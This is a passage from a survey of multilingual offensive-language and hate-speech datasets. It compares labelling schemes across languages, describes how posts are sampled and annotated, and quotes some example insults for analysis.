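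Converting GermEval's labels to OLID's works little better than the reverse. Insult and abuse both become "offensive, targeted", but neither GermEval label records whether the target was a person or a group. Even profanity does not always match untargeted offence. One of OLID's examples, a crude remark about a woman's body, is labelled as targeting an individual, but GermEval gives a very similar tweet as an example of profanity.

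Converting GermEval's four classes into hate, abusive and neutral merges profanity with insult, so a platform can no longer use the labels to ignore harmless swearing, and the distinction cannot be recovered afterwards. For example, *AfriHate* has 5,238 abusive tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, but the labels do not show how many contain only swearing. Most GermEval abuse would become hate, but the landlord example would have to move to abusive.

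Merging classes loses detail, but a wrong conversion is worse because it trains a classifier on incorrect labels. The clearest danger is in the four-class scheme's "other" class, which includes threats. Converting it to "not offensive" or "neutral" would mislabel those threats, which both OLID and *AfriHate* treat as serious offences. A team combining the datasets should therefore search the "other" class for threats before converting anything. Untargeted swearing needs a similar check in the Bengali conversion. Seemann and colleagues found an English comment containing "fucking" that annotators of the same aggression dataset had labelled non-aggressive, while under OLID any profanity is offensive.

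### What direct comparisons found

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares classes within and between six public datasets, representing each class by the average meaning of its words, as measured by word vectors. It concludes that dataset builders define equivalent concepts in many different ways, which makes most of the datasets incompatible.

Seemann's team reached a similar conclusion by reading guidelines and posts from nine datasets, five in English and four in German. For instance, threats count as hate speech in HatEval and another English dataset, but only as offensive in HASOC. The organisers of GermEval 2021 replaced "offensive" with "toxic", a label that also covers shouting in capital letters and accusing someone of lying.

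Annotators evidently do not always apply a shared labelling scheme in the same way. The team checked 500 posts per dataset and disputed 25% of the labels in the English part of HASOC but only 2% in the German part, although both parts use the same definitions. In OLID they disputed 13.6% of the labels, many of them for insults that annotators had marked as inoffensive.

They then measured the effect on classifiers, using three simple models based on word counts. GermEval 2018 and 2019 share their definitions and annotation guidelines, and models trained on the 2018 data did slightly better on the 2019 test set than models trained on the 2019 data, by an average of 0.19 points of macro-F1. On the 2021 test set, models trained on the 2018 data scored 3.23 points lower than models trained on the 2021 data. Models trained on the 2021 data had larger losses on the earlier test sets, scoring 8.22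 points lower on the 2018 set and 5.23 points lower on the 2019 set than models trained on data from the same year as the test set.

Those losses are not due to the new definition alone, because the 2021 comments come from Facebook instead of Twitter and their annotators could read the surrounding discussion. The experiment therefore shows that German datasets with similar aims can differ enough to cause such losses, but it does not show how much of the loss a common definition would prevent.

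Relabelling the same posts avoids this problem, because only the scheme and the annotators change. In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled OLID's offensive tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive, and called the result AbuseEval. According to Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), who built on it in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, tweets with profanity or slurs became explicit abuse, other offensive tweets became implicit abuse, and tweets that were not abusive or not interpretable became "not abusive". OLID's offensive class is therefore broader than abuse, even in the everyday sense of the word.

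GermEval and AbuseEval also define "explicit" differently. The invented post about the lazy, dim mayor is explicit in GermEval's scheme but would be implicit under AbuseEval's rule, as Parent's team describes it, because it contains no profanity or slur. Classifiers that look for "implicit abuse" in the two datasets are therefore doing different tasks, and their results aren't directly comparable.

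Parent and colleagues asked five annotators whether each of the 798 tweets with implicit abuse attacked an identity group. The majority label was identity abuse for 395 tweets, other abuse for 393 and no abuse for 10. A single "abusive" label had therefore combined two kinds of tweet in almost equal numbers. But the count of 395 depends on a broad definition of identity, which includes professions, political parties and the inhabitants of a city. The definition also excludes any attack on a single member of a group, whereas HatEval includes such an attack if the writer targets the person for being an immigrant.

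Kaddoura and Al-Kohlani (2026) relabelled HatEval itself for the same reason. *Mapping Multiclass-Targeted Hate Speech in Online Discourse* argues that binary labels obscure differences between targeted groups. Its 5,455 texts have separate labels for direct insults and for several kinds of gender-based, racial, ethnic, religious and xenophobic hate speech. Any dataset whose text is available can be relabelled, but this takes nearly as much work as labelling new posts.

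### Four German classes in Romanian

The four classes reached Romanian through people who knew GermEval well. Andrei Paraschiv, who co-developed the best system for separating offensive from other tweets in GermEval 2019, is the contact for ReaderBench's *RO-Offense-Sequences*, a dataset of reader comments from the sports news site gsp.ro. Its description says that the definitions are "loosely" based on GermEval's. The class proportions are nevertheless very different from the German ones:

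| Class | Romanian comments | Share of all comments | Share of offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 4,572 | 36.7% | – |
| Profanity | 1,617 | 13.0% | 20.5% |
| Insult | 2,795 | 22.5% | 35.5% |
| Abuse | 3,461 | 27.8% | 44.0% |

In the German data from 2018, 119 of 8,541 tweets (1.4%) were profanity, so the Romanian share is 9.3 times as high. Two differences multiply to produce this ratio. Offensive posts of any kind are 1.9 times as common in the Romanian data (63.3% of comments, compared with 33.8% of the German tweets), and profanity's share of those offensive posts is 5.0 times as high (20.5% compared with 4.1%).

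The source of the tweets probably explains a large part of the second factor. According to Seemann's team, the German tweets came from about 100 users, mainly on the far right, and migration was the dominant theme. People who post to attack migrants will write many insults and much abuse, but they have less reason to swear without a target than football fans reacting to a missed penalty.

Other datasets support the idea that the German figure is unusually low. OLID's category of untargeted offence, which is roughly comparable to profanity, makes up 9% of the offensive comments in the Albanian data. Zampieri's team collected English tweets by searching for very common words such as "the" and "of", and used several models to label them. Of the 188,974 offensive tweets sorted by whether they had a target, 21% had none, almost exactly the Romanian share. The match may be a coincidence, because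 models produced the English labels, but it suggests that GermEval's choice of users needs explaining as much as the Romanian swearing does.

The Romanian selection rules do not help to explain the gap. ReaderBench removed comments with three asterisks in a row because editors or automatic filters had already censored most of them. They also dropped comments of fewer than 50 characters, such as a bare "Damn!" Both rules should have lowered the share of profanity. ReaderBench mention no search for offensive words, so the high share of offensive comments means that the readers were very hostile, that the annotators applied the classes broadly, or both.

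A looser definition could also have contributed to the gap. ReaderBench repeat GermEval's rule that profanity must not target a person, but also allow the label where someone uses profane words "without ascribing some negative qualities to a target". Under this wording, "Go to hell, Martin" could be labelled profanity in the Romanian dataset, although it would probably be an insult in the German one. The Romanian class also explicitly includes swearwords with hidden letters or deliberate misspellings, which commenters have good reason to use on a site with an automatic filter. This rule would only help explain the gap if German annotators would have labelled such posts differently.

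Profanity makes up 4.1% of offensive posts in the German data. For the definition alone to bring the Romanian share down to that level, about 1,290 of the 1,617 Romanian comments labelled profanity, or four in five, would have to be insults or abuse under the German rules. Some may well be curses aimed at a player or another reader, but it seems unlikely that so many are.

The remaining possible explanation is language. Romanian speakers may swear more often than German speakers, or have more expressions that annotators recognise as swearing, but comparing sports comments with political tweets cannot show either. A better test would use ReaderBench's *RO-FB-Offense*, which sorts 4,455 comments on Facebook live broadcasts into the same four classes. If profanity were much rarer there than under the sports articles, the source would matter more than the language. A firm answer would require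 the same annotators to label Romanian and German comments about the same kind of event.

Romanian also shows the drawback of having several schemes. Manolescu and Çöltekin (2021) created a third Romanian dataset, *ROFF*, with 5,000 Twitter posts, and based their guidelines on those for other languages so that researchers could compare results. *ROFF* is therefore easier to use with datasets in other languages than with the other two Romanian datasets, which use GermEval's classes.

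### What each language has to define for itself

Annotators can have a correct translation of GermEval's definitions and still be unable to choose a label, because the definitions depend on which words are conventional insults and which identities are despised, and a German list of either would not fit another language.

**Curses about God, fate and family.** One of OffensEval's Arabic examples, "May God curse you, O coward, O son of a dog," combines a religious curse, an accusation of cowardice and an insult to the target's family. Under the four-class definitions, "coward" is enough to make it an insult. Without that word, annotators would need one rule for curses that name a person but no fault, and another for insults that literally describe a relative. An isiXhosa example in *AfriHate* accuses someone of never having gone to Sunday school. A Yorùbá example describes everyone in a Nigerian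 party as *oloriburuku*, which the published translation renders as "unfortunate", a word an English reader would take for sympathy.

Whether comparing a person to an animal is an ordinary insult or dehumanising depends on what the animal stands for. "You are a cow" is a targeted insult in the Albanian data, and *AfriHate* includes a Kinyarwanda tweet calling someone a "dog man". Asking whether people exterminate the animal would not be a good test of dehumanisation for "pig" in Arabic, where the insult may be about religious impurity.

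Platforms and datasets cover caste and clan inconsistently. Ajvazi and Hardmeier quote the characteristics that Facebook and YouTube protected at the time, and only Facebook's list includes caste. HASOC, which covers Hindi, mentions "social status". *AfriHate* has no target for caste or clan, so annotators would have to use ethnicity or "other". In its Somali example, the writer asks how someone from "the large Jarer community" dares to support a politician's move. The example contains no swearword, so an annotator who does not know the community's position in Somali society would have little reason to label it. The Marathi dataset labels tweets only as offensive or not, so its labels cannot be used to count how many offensive tweets are about caste.

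**Political affiliation.** Political hostility dominates the hate labels in several of *AfriHate*'s languages:

| Language | Hate posts | Politics | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 1,096 (86%) | 94 (7%) | 10 (1%) |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 2,251 (77%) | 573 (19%) | 16 (1%) |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 1,550 (68%) | 462 (20%) | 31 (1%) |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 1,247 (56%) | 902 (40%) | 130 (6%) |
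| Swahili | 3,974 | 233 (6%) | 2,799 (70%) | 336 (8%) |

A post can have several targets, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The percentages also depend on how the posts were collected. The Kinyarwanda team, for example, collected tweets from public figures known for hateful posts, which probably raised the share of politics. For some other languages, the published counts are inconsistent. For Somali, the total is 388 hate posts, but the number with a political target is given as 703.

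Whether political affiliation counts as a target therefore changes how many posts are labelled as hate. If a researcher removed politics from the list of targets, the Tigrinya dataset would go from 2,940 hate posts to about 690, or from 58% of all posts to 14%. The posts that lost the hate label would move to the abusive class, where a platform might treat them less seriously. HASOC's definition of hate speech and the group category in the Albanian dataset both include political affiliation, but the Facebook and YouTube lists that Ajvazi and Hardmeier quote do not.

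There is a good argument for leaving political affiliation out. People choose their politics, democracies depend on harsh criticism of parties, and a government could use a rule against "political hate" to silence its opponents. But party and ethnicity are often hard to separate. In a Twi example from *AfriHate*, the writer calls "the Ewe people who are members of NDC" animals. The Ewe are an ethnic group and the NDC is a large Ghanaian party. If a rule protected only ethnicity, annotators would have to guess which of the two the writer meant to attack. Many Ethiopian parties also represent particular ethnic groups, so an attack on their supporters can easily be an attack on the group.

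Parent and colleagues count attacks on a policy's supporters as identity abuse, but not criticism of the policy itself. For example, "Gun control is stupid" is acceptable, but calling its supporters stupid is not. This rule would help in any language because it lets annotators include political affiliation as an identity without labelling every complaint about a government as hate. It would not settle every case, because people often use a party's name to mean both the organisation and its voters.

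The definitions also need to match the list of targets. *AfriHate*'s annotators could choose politics as a target, but the definition of hate in their guidelines does not name it, leaving it to fall under "other characteristics". Four of the five prompts that the researchers gave to language models also omit it. A model that follows those prompts closely might therefore label an attack on a party's supporters as abusive instead of hateful, and misclassify most of the Tigrinya hate posts.

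### How local are the Arabic taxonomies?

In *Classifying offensive language in Arabic*, Liebeskind, Afawi and colleagues (2024) set out to design a scheme for Modern Standard Arabic and the Levantine dialect. They point out that earlier work had concentrated on Indo-European languages. They adapted a general taxonomy called SOL (simplified offensive language), which Liebeskind had helped to develop, rather than starting from Arabic alone.

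The Arabic version has six levels for explicit offence and a seventh for implicit offence. Annotators record whether a text is offensive, what kind of target it has, whether it mentions the target, whether it is vulgar, how strong the offence is and which aspects it involves, such as racism, sexism or classism. One target type is an individual attacked with respect to a group. This fills a gap in OLID, where annotators have to choose between the individual and the group.

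In *Fine-Grained Arabic Offensive Language Classification with Taxonomy, Sentiment, and Emotions*, Vanetik, Litvak and Liebeskind (2025) had three native speakers relabel the original 500 texts at the explicit levels. The first annotators had often marked only one aspect of a text that had several, or chosen "other" where a specific aspect applied. Under the new rules, annotators label each text as either an insult or hate speech, and decide separately whether it also contains a threat or tries to discredit someone. An insult that contains a threat therefore gets both labels, whereas the four-class scheme records only the insult.

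Agreement was high on the general levels, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.93 for the type of target and 0.88 for vulgarity. It was good for some aspects, including sexism (0.80) and religion (0.76). It was poor for classism (0.32), homophobia (0.20) and ableism (0.13). Some of these aspects are rare in the 500 texts, and kappa is unreliable for rare labels, so the low values do not prove that the categories are useless in Arabic.

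The examples give a better reason for doubt. Among the texts whose labels changed, one says that a dog is loyal but "this one is a filthy pig", and its aspect is ableism. Another mocks a man as a cuckold, and its aspect is homophobia. Neither aspect fits well, because the first text is an animal insult and the second is about sexual honour within a family. The taxonomy has no aspect for either, and its list of aspects resembles the lists of protected characteristics in English-language policies. The Arabic taxonomies therefore use local data and annotators, but their categories are less local.

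To build a scheme from the language itself, researchers would collect offensive posts, ask native speakers to group them by what makes them offensive, and then name the categories. This might well produce separate classes for insults to someone's mother or for accusations of impiety. But it would take longer than adapting an existing scheme, and researchers would have no data in other languages with the same labels to train on.

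### One scheme or many?

The best argument for a shared scheme is practical. A team with 2,500 labelled posts can gain from thousands of posts in related languages, as the Marathi experiments show, but only if the labels are compatible. A shared scheme also means a small team doesn't have to invent and test its own guidelines. Without one, nobody can tell whether a classifier does worse in Greek than in Turkish because of the language or because the task is different. Zampieri's team chose one scheme for five languages partly to make datasets more consistent.

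However, most of these teams share only OLID's Level A, which labels a post as offensive or not. Those labels are compatible across languages largely because they leave out everything on which languages might differ. Datasets that share a scheme can also be less comparable than they look. The HASOC figures show that labels can be far less reliable in one language than in another under identical definitions. A shared scheme that omitted politics would make the Tigrinya and Swahili data look comparable by moving most of the Tigrinya hate posts into another class.

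Local schemes are better at recognising what people in a community find offensive, but they can also reflect that community's prejudices. All four annotators of the Albanian dataset were ethnic Albanians, and one of the comments they judged was a contemptuous remark about Roma in government. If a country's majority writes the list of groups that hate speech can target, it may leave out the minority it despises most. An international list offers some protection against this.

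The most sensible compromise seems to be to ask the same separate questions about swearing, threats and targets in every language, and let its speakers settle the details. They would list the conventional insults and add groups, such as clans or castes, to a common minimum list. The dataset should store the specific target as well as the final label. *AfriHate* already does this for its hate posts, so a researcher who does not regard political hostility as hate can remove the 2,251 Tigrinya posts from the hate class.

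## How are offensive posts found when most posts are harmless?

The simplest way to collect posts for labelling is to sample them at random, but annotators then spend most of their time on harmless ones. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) drew 30,000 random tweets from users in Nigeria and had three people label each one. They found 49 hateful tweets (0.16%) and roughly 480 that were offensive but not hateful (1.6%). At that rate, a team would have to label more than 600,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones.

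### How rare is offensive language?

Estimates from random samples vary by platform, language and definition. In *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter*, Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues (2020) took three samples of 1,000 Arabic tweets on different days and found that only 1–2% were offensive, even counting pornographic advertisements. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), offensive language generally makes up less than 3% of social media content.

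Two samples are far above that level. The Turkish team in OffensEval 2020 sampled tweets evenly from the Twitter stream, filtering only by common Turkish words, and about 19% of its 35,284 tweets were offensive by Zampieri and colleagues' counts. Gaim and colleagues found that 14.3% of a random sample of Tigrinya YouTube comments were abusive. Comments under popular videos may be more hostile than tweets, which could explain the Tigrinya figure but not the Turkish one. The Turkish annotators may have applied the label more broadly than the Arabic ones did.

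Hate speech is rarer still. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 20,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used tweets from the same day but found an average of only 0.29% across the eight languages. Different definitions of hate speech probably explain most of the gap. *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of German hate, while the later study applied Twitter's own policy. Without political hate, *HateDay*'s German figure falls from 1.0% to about 0.34%, close to the later study's 0.25%.

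A small random sample can still measure how common offensive posts are. A thousand tweets are enough to show that 1–2% are offensive. At the Nigerian rate, though, they would include only one or two hateful tweets, so researchers need another way to find training examples.

### Searching for words

Most teams search for posts that contain offensive words. *NaijaHate* compiled a list of 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names of often-attacked communities, and used it to select 1,607 tweets for labelling. A third of these tweets were hateful, about 200 times the rate in the random sample.

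But of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample, 46 contained none of the keywords. A search for those words would have missed about 94% of them, although 49 tweets are too few for a precise estimate. GermEval's organisers tried searching for words such as "Idiot" and "Schmarotzer" (freeloader), but rejected the method because the query word was usually the only offensive term in the tweets they retrieved. A classifier trained on such tweets would mostly learn the developers' own search words.

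*Hidden behind the obvious* found that a keyword search raises the share of posts that are offensive but lowers the share of offensive posts that are abusive. This fits the earlier finding that people often use swearwords without attacking anyone.

In many low-resource languages, nobody has compiled a good list of offensive words, and people improvise spellings, so searching for one listed form misses many others. Mubarak and colleagues decided against using a list for Arabic because offensive words differ between dialects and countries, and any list would favour some dialects and countries over others. The Danish team in OffensEval used abusive search terms for only half of its data to limit these problems.

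### Following users: GermEval's method

Wiegand and colleagues sampled tweets by user instead of by keyword. They used rules of thumb to find users who regularly posted offensive tweets, and sampled from the timelines of about 100 users in total. This gave them a more varied vocabulary than keywords had, and also some harmless tweets, because few people post only abuse. If 2% of German tweets are offensive, a random sample of 8,541 tweets would include about 170 offensive ones. Their dataset of that size has 2,890.

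The timelines were also biased by topic. Most of the offensive tweets were about migrants or the German government, while the harmless ones were often about something else. As a result, "Merkel", "Maas" and "Flüchtlinge" (refugees) appeared almost exclusively in offensive tweets, and a classifier could have scored well by flagging every tweet that contained these words.

The organisers therefore added arbitrary tweets from across the political spectrum that contained these words. They deliberately included tweets from users who often harshly criticised the government or its refugee policy. If they had added only friendly or neutral tweets, a classifier could still have learned that any negative remark about Merkel is offensive.

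They also put all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Suppose someone who constantly insults politicians always misspells the same word. If this person's tweets were in both sets, a classifier could recognise the misspelling and label the test tweets correctly without having learned anything about insults. The organisers found that dropping this rule would raise the F1 of supervised classifiers by about seven points, but this gain would not carry over to tweets by users who weren't in the training set.

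Even with these precautions, the dataset mainly represents people who offend often. It contains little from someone who loses their temper once a year.

### A grammatical cue

The Arabic particle *yā* comes before the name or description of the person addressed, like "O" in old-fashioned English. Mubarak and colleagues noticed that it was common in offensive tweets. They found that 5% of tweets with one such particle were offensive, compared with 19% of those with at least two. The pattern matches insults such as "O dog, O dirty one", but also affectionate phrases such as "O my mother, O kind one".

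They collected 660,000 tweets with the double particle in three weeks of April and May 2019. They then took the 10,000 most frequent phrases between the particles and picked one random tweet for each, so that no single catchphrase could dominate. They labelled 1,915 of these 10,000 tweets as offensive. OffensEval used a version with 1,991 offensive tweets, or 20%.

The particle occurs in every Arabic dialect and is not tied to any topic. The harmless tweets in the dataset contain it too, so a classifier cannot rely on it to identify offensive ones. However, the pattern finds tweets addressed to someone and is likely to miss contemptuous remarks about someone, such as the invented example "Valley people are born thieves, every one of them". Attacks on groups are often phrased this way.

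Few languages have an equivalent of the double *yā*, though the Greek team in OffensEval tried something similar by searching for "you are". *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) searches for emojis that often accompany offence, including animals, angry faces and a shoe, a method that should be easier to transfer. Of the roughly 13,000 tweets labelled, 35% were offensive. Other languages would need a somewhat different list, since the animals used as insults vary. The method cannot find offensive posts that have no emojis.

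### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* first had to find tweets in the right language. Twitter's tools could filter for Amharic and Tigrinya but not for other African languages, so the study searched with a combination of keywords, usernames, hashtags, locations and very common words.

To get keywords, the researchers asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial terms. They then asked social media influencers to invite their followers to submit more through an anonymous form, which brought in words from people of many backgrounds. The researchers added terms from two existing collections, and native speakers checked the lists. This produced 626 hateful or abusive keywords for Kinyarwanda but only 36 for Swahili.

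Keywords and locations don't determine a tweet's language. A tweet from Lagos might be in Yorùbá, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin or English. Existing language identification software was often inaccurate on African social media posts, so the team built its own. They continued pretraining AfroXLMR, a multilingual encoder adapted to African languages, on text in 511 mostly low-resource languages, then fine-tuned it on social media posts labelled by language. Annotators marked any remaining tweets in the wrong language, and the team removed them.

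For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers gathered all the tweets by hand, using keywords and the accounts of public figures who often posted hateful or abusive content. For Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili, the team also relabelled posts from existing datasets.

A pilot round then showed that many of the tweets were harmless despite the keywords. Most of the Hausa tweets were neutral, partly because a word such as *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. In eight languages, including Hausa and Twi, annotators therefore picked out tweets that seemed hateful or abusive from a separate pool. Three annotators labelled each selected tweet, and the choice of the person who had picked it out counted as a fourth vote.

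This pre-selection is quick and needs no software, but it favours offence that is obvious at a glance, so it probably misses much of the sarcasm and wordplay. The fourth vote is not independent, because it comes from the person who chose the tweet for seeming offensive. The selection can also leave too few neutral tweets. Only 180 of the 3,901 Twi tweets in the final dataset (4.6%) are neutral, which gives a classifier very little ordinary Twi to learn from.

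The shares of hate in *AfriHate*, such as 58.0% in Tigrinya and 3.1% in Yorùbá, therefore do not show how common hate is in each language.

### Letting a classifier choose

In active learning, a classifier helps to select the posts that people label next. The *NaijaHate* team used a variant called certainty sampling:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the 1,607 tweets from the keyword search.
2. Use it to score 100 million unlabelled tweets for hatefulness.
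3. Have annotators label 100 tweets from the highest-scoring 10%.
4. Add these to the training data and start again.

After 25 rounds, the team had 2,500 more labelled tweets. A quarter were hateful, a slightly lower share than in the keyword sample, but these hateful tweets were much more varied. 72.5% of them contained none of the original keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample. To test whether this variety helped, the team trained models on subsets of the two samples with the same size and class proportions. Models trained on the active-learning tweets consistently did better on random tweets.

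Certainty sampling can miss some kinds of offensive tweets because annotators see only those the classifier already scores as likely to be offensive. If the first keywords include no insults against people with disabilities, for example, the classifier may give tweets with such insults low scores in every round, so annotators never label them and the classifier can't learn from them. Drawing from the top 10% of scores instead of only the very highest reduces this risk but does not remove it.

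*AfriHate* considers active learning unsuitable for hate speech in under-resourced African languages because models tend to be culturally insensitive. It relabelled the tweets marked hateful or offensive when reusing some of the Nigerian data. This check seems of limited use because people, not the model, had assigned the original labels, and relabelling cannot recover tweets that the model passed over.

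### Expanding a word list by meaning: the Tigrinya method

Gaim's team wanted to use keywords to find offensive posts efficiently without depending on a fixed list of insults, which hardly existed for Tigrinya. They began by training word2vec on their 4.1 million YouTube comments. This program represents each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. If people write both "useless donkey" and "useless goat", the lists for "donkey" and "goat" will probably be similar.

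The team then chose seed words by hand. They included derogatory terms but also common words, names of political parties and words for races and religions. A program expanded the list in three rounds:

- In the first round, it found the 50 nearest neighbours of each seed word.
- In the second, it found the 25 nearest neighbours of each term on the longer list.
- In the third, it found the 10 nearest neighbours of each.

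The program looked for words with similar meanings but different forms, since Tigrinya words have many grammatical endings and the neighbours could otherwise have been variants of a single word. After the team removed duplicates, the final list had 8,728 terms. Without any overlap, a single seed could have led to 50 × 25 × 10 = 12,500 new terms in the last round alone, so the searches must have repeatedly found the same words. Using fewer neighbours in each round makes sense because each round moves further from the words a person chose.

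Finally, the team selected 15,000 comments so that every term appeared at least twice, and added 5,000 random comments as a control group. Annotators labelled 13,717 of these 20,000. The share of abusive comments was 65.2% among those from the expanded list and 14.3% in the control group, so the method found abuse about 4.6 times as often as random selection.

Gaim and colleagues also report that the language in their selection is more varied. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 27.6% for their selection, 18.2% for comments found with existing lists of toxic words, and 7.2% for all 4.1 million comments. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The ratio falls as a text gets longer and words recur, so the full collection was bound to score low. A selection that has to cover 8,728 terms is also bound to be varied.

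The control group is the most valuable part of the design because it shows how far the finished dataset, in which 56% of the comments are abusive, is from ordinary traffic. Counting the abusive comments in the control group that contain none of the 8,728 terms could also show what the expansion misses. It would miss any insult that people use in contexts unlike those of the seeds.

### When the sampling rule becomes a false cue

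A classifier can learn to treat a topic as a sign of offensiveness if the sampling rule collects offensive posts on that topic and harmless posts on others. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, demonstrated this with a widely used collection of 16,165 English tweets by Waseem and Hovy. The search terms used to build the collection had produced many sexist tweets about women as football commentators.

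They ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word is associated with a class:

PMI = log₂(share of abusive posts among posts with the word / share of abusive posts overall)

In this collection, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word is associated with abusive tweets. A word with no association has a PMI of 0, and a word would have a PMI of log₂(0.95/0.353), or about 1.43, if 95% of the tweets containing it were abusive. The four highest-ranking words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter collection, which started from a random sample, nearly all the top words were swearwords and slurs.

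The researchers then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and applied it to 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% of the 500 were. Removing 25 topic words from the collection lowered the classifier's macro-F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, so part of its score had come from recognising the topic.

One account had written 99% of the racist tweets in the collection, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. Some research teams reported good results on this collection after giving their classifiers information about the author, but a classifier that learns to recognise these three accounts cannot find racism or sexism from anyone else.

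An ordinary test set does not expose such shortcuts, because it comes from the same biased sample. Wiegand and his co-authors recommend testing on a different dataset. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets reached a macro-F1 of only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. Different platforms and definitions probably account for some of that drop. If a language has no second dataset, researchers can at least list the words most strongly associated with each class, add random posts containing the suspicious ones, and limit posts per author. In Tigrinya, political party names would be worth checking first, since they were among the seed words.

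A random test set is a better check, but it is expensive. Across the models tested in *NaijaHate*, average precision, which summarises precision at all levels of recall, was 74% on tweets held out from the enriched samples and 21% on random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because hate is rare in the random sample.

### After free access to Twitter

Most of these methods depended on free access to Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets a program request posts in bulk. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that 92% of Arabic, 86% of Spanish and 83% of Turkish hate speech datasets came from Twitter. The *AfriHate* team could collect up to 10 million tweets a month before Twitter suspended free academic access.

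In February 2023, Twitter announced a charge of $100 a month for low-level use of its API, according to Northeastern University's *Researcher disaster relief groups might have to pay Twitter for critical data*. The company, now X, later doubled the entry price to $200, and Heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* gives the price of the next plan as $5,000 a month. In February 2026, X switched to charging by use. Customers buy credits in advance, and prices vary by type of request. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) says that only "public utility apps" kept free access, while other users of the free plan got a single $10 voucher. According to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026), the new terms are for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and commercial users still need an enterprise plan.

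Paying by use may be cheaper than $200 a month for a team that needs a few thousand tweets from known accounts. It costs much more when a team collects many posts to label a few. The Arabic team downloaded 66 tweets for every one it labelled, and the Nigerian project started from 2.2 billion tweets.

Researchers can fall back on old collections. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues used tweets from a single day in 2022. But its public files contain tweet identifiers instead of text, so reading the tweets requires access to X, and some are no longer there. Within five months of posting, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, so a copy downloaded later would lack many of the examples researchers most need.

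Researchers who need new data can use platforms other than Twitter. Gaim and colleagues chose YouTube mainly because Tigrinya speakers use it more than Twitter. In the web traffic statistics they cite for Eritrea, YouTube has a 36% share and Twitter has 9%.

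## Who labels the posts, and how far do they agree?

English-language projects can hire annotators by the task on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The *AfriHate* team could not find annotators for African languages there, so it recruited and trained three to 11 native speakers per language. In each language, a native speaker also led the work and checked its quality. Other projects recruit students. *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) employed four computer science undergraduates, all native speakers, to label about 10,000 tweets.

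When so few people label the posts, each annotator's background has a large effect on the data. The Bengali team recruited its student annotators through departmental emails at an Indian institute, yet some of the tweets they labelled attack Bangladeshis.

### From codebook to final label

Das and colleagues wrote a codebook with definitions and examples of hateful, offensive and normal tweets. Two doctoral students who had worked on malicious content before labelled 100 tweets as reference answers. In a pilot round, each undergraduate labelled 30 of these tweets and reviewed any mistakes with the team. The team also used the undergraduates' feedback to refine the instructions.

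In the main round, the students started with a batch of 100 tweets and moved on to batches of 500 as they became faster. Two students labelled each tweet independently. If they disagreed, one of the doctoral students labelled it too, and the team kept the label that two of the three had chosen. If all three chose different labels, the team dropped the tweet.

Other teams settle disagreements differently. *AfriHate* used the majority label from three or four annotators, and the Tigrinya team gave two experts the final say on its test set. In *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026), three annotators had two days of training and a pilot round of 500 posts, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. Discussion can reveal an allusion that two of the three missed, but it can also let a confident annotator talk the others into a mistake.

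Dropping the posts on which everyone disagrees is convenient but, like GermEval's exclusions, makes the dataset easier than real traffic.

Some teams use the pilot to test annotators before the main round. In *A Multilingual Dataset for Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection*, Aliyu, Wajiga and Murtala (2024) had three native speakers of each language (Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo) label 100 tweets in that language. If agreement was below 60%, they retrained the annotators and gave them another 100. This catches misunderstandings early, but annotators who get several attempts may pass by luck. The paper reports the threshold but not the agreement in the main round.

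### Protecting the annotators

Reading abuse for hours can harm people's mental health. Das and colleagues advised their students to take regular breaks, gave them plenty of time and met them every week to check how they were coping. *AfriHate*'s annotators earned more than the minimum wage and could stop at any time. Several languages had only three annotators, so a team that lets annotators quit needs replacements ready.

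The number of labels per post also determines how much abuse annotators read. In 2018, GermEval's three organisers all labelled the same 300 tweets and divided up the rest. This required 600 more readings than the minimum of one per tweet, whereas labelling all 8,541 tweets three times would have required 17,082 more.

Onuoha and colleagues accept limiting exposure to offensive posts as a defensible reason for not reporting agreement. They found an agreement figure for the language's own labels in only six of the 25 dataset portions they examined. Having more than one annotator label the same few hundred posts seems a better compromise than reporting no figure, because it adds little reading. However, it cannot correct the labels on the remaining posts. About 96% of the German tweets were labelled by only one person, whose mistakes went into the data uncorrected.

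### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and each marks 10 as offensive. They agree on 90 posts, of which both mark five as offensive and 85 as harmless. Their observed agreement, Po, is 0.90. But two people who each picked 10 posts at random would also agree on most of the harmless ones. Kappa corrects for this:

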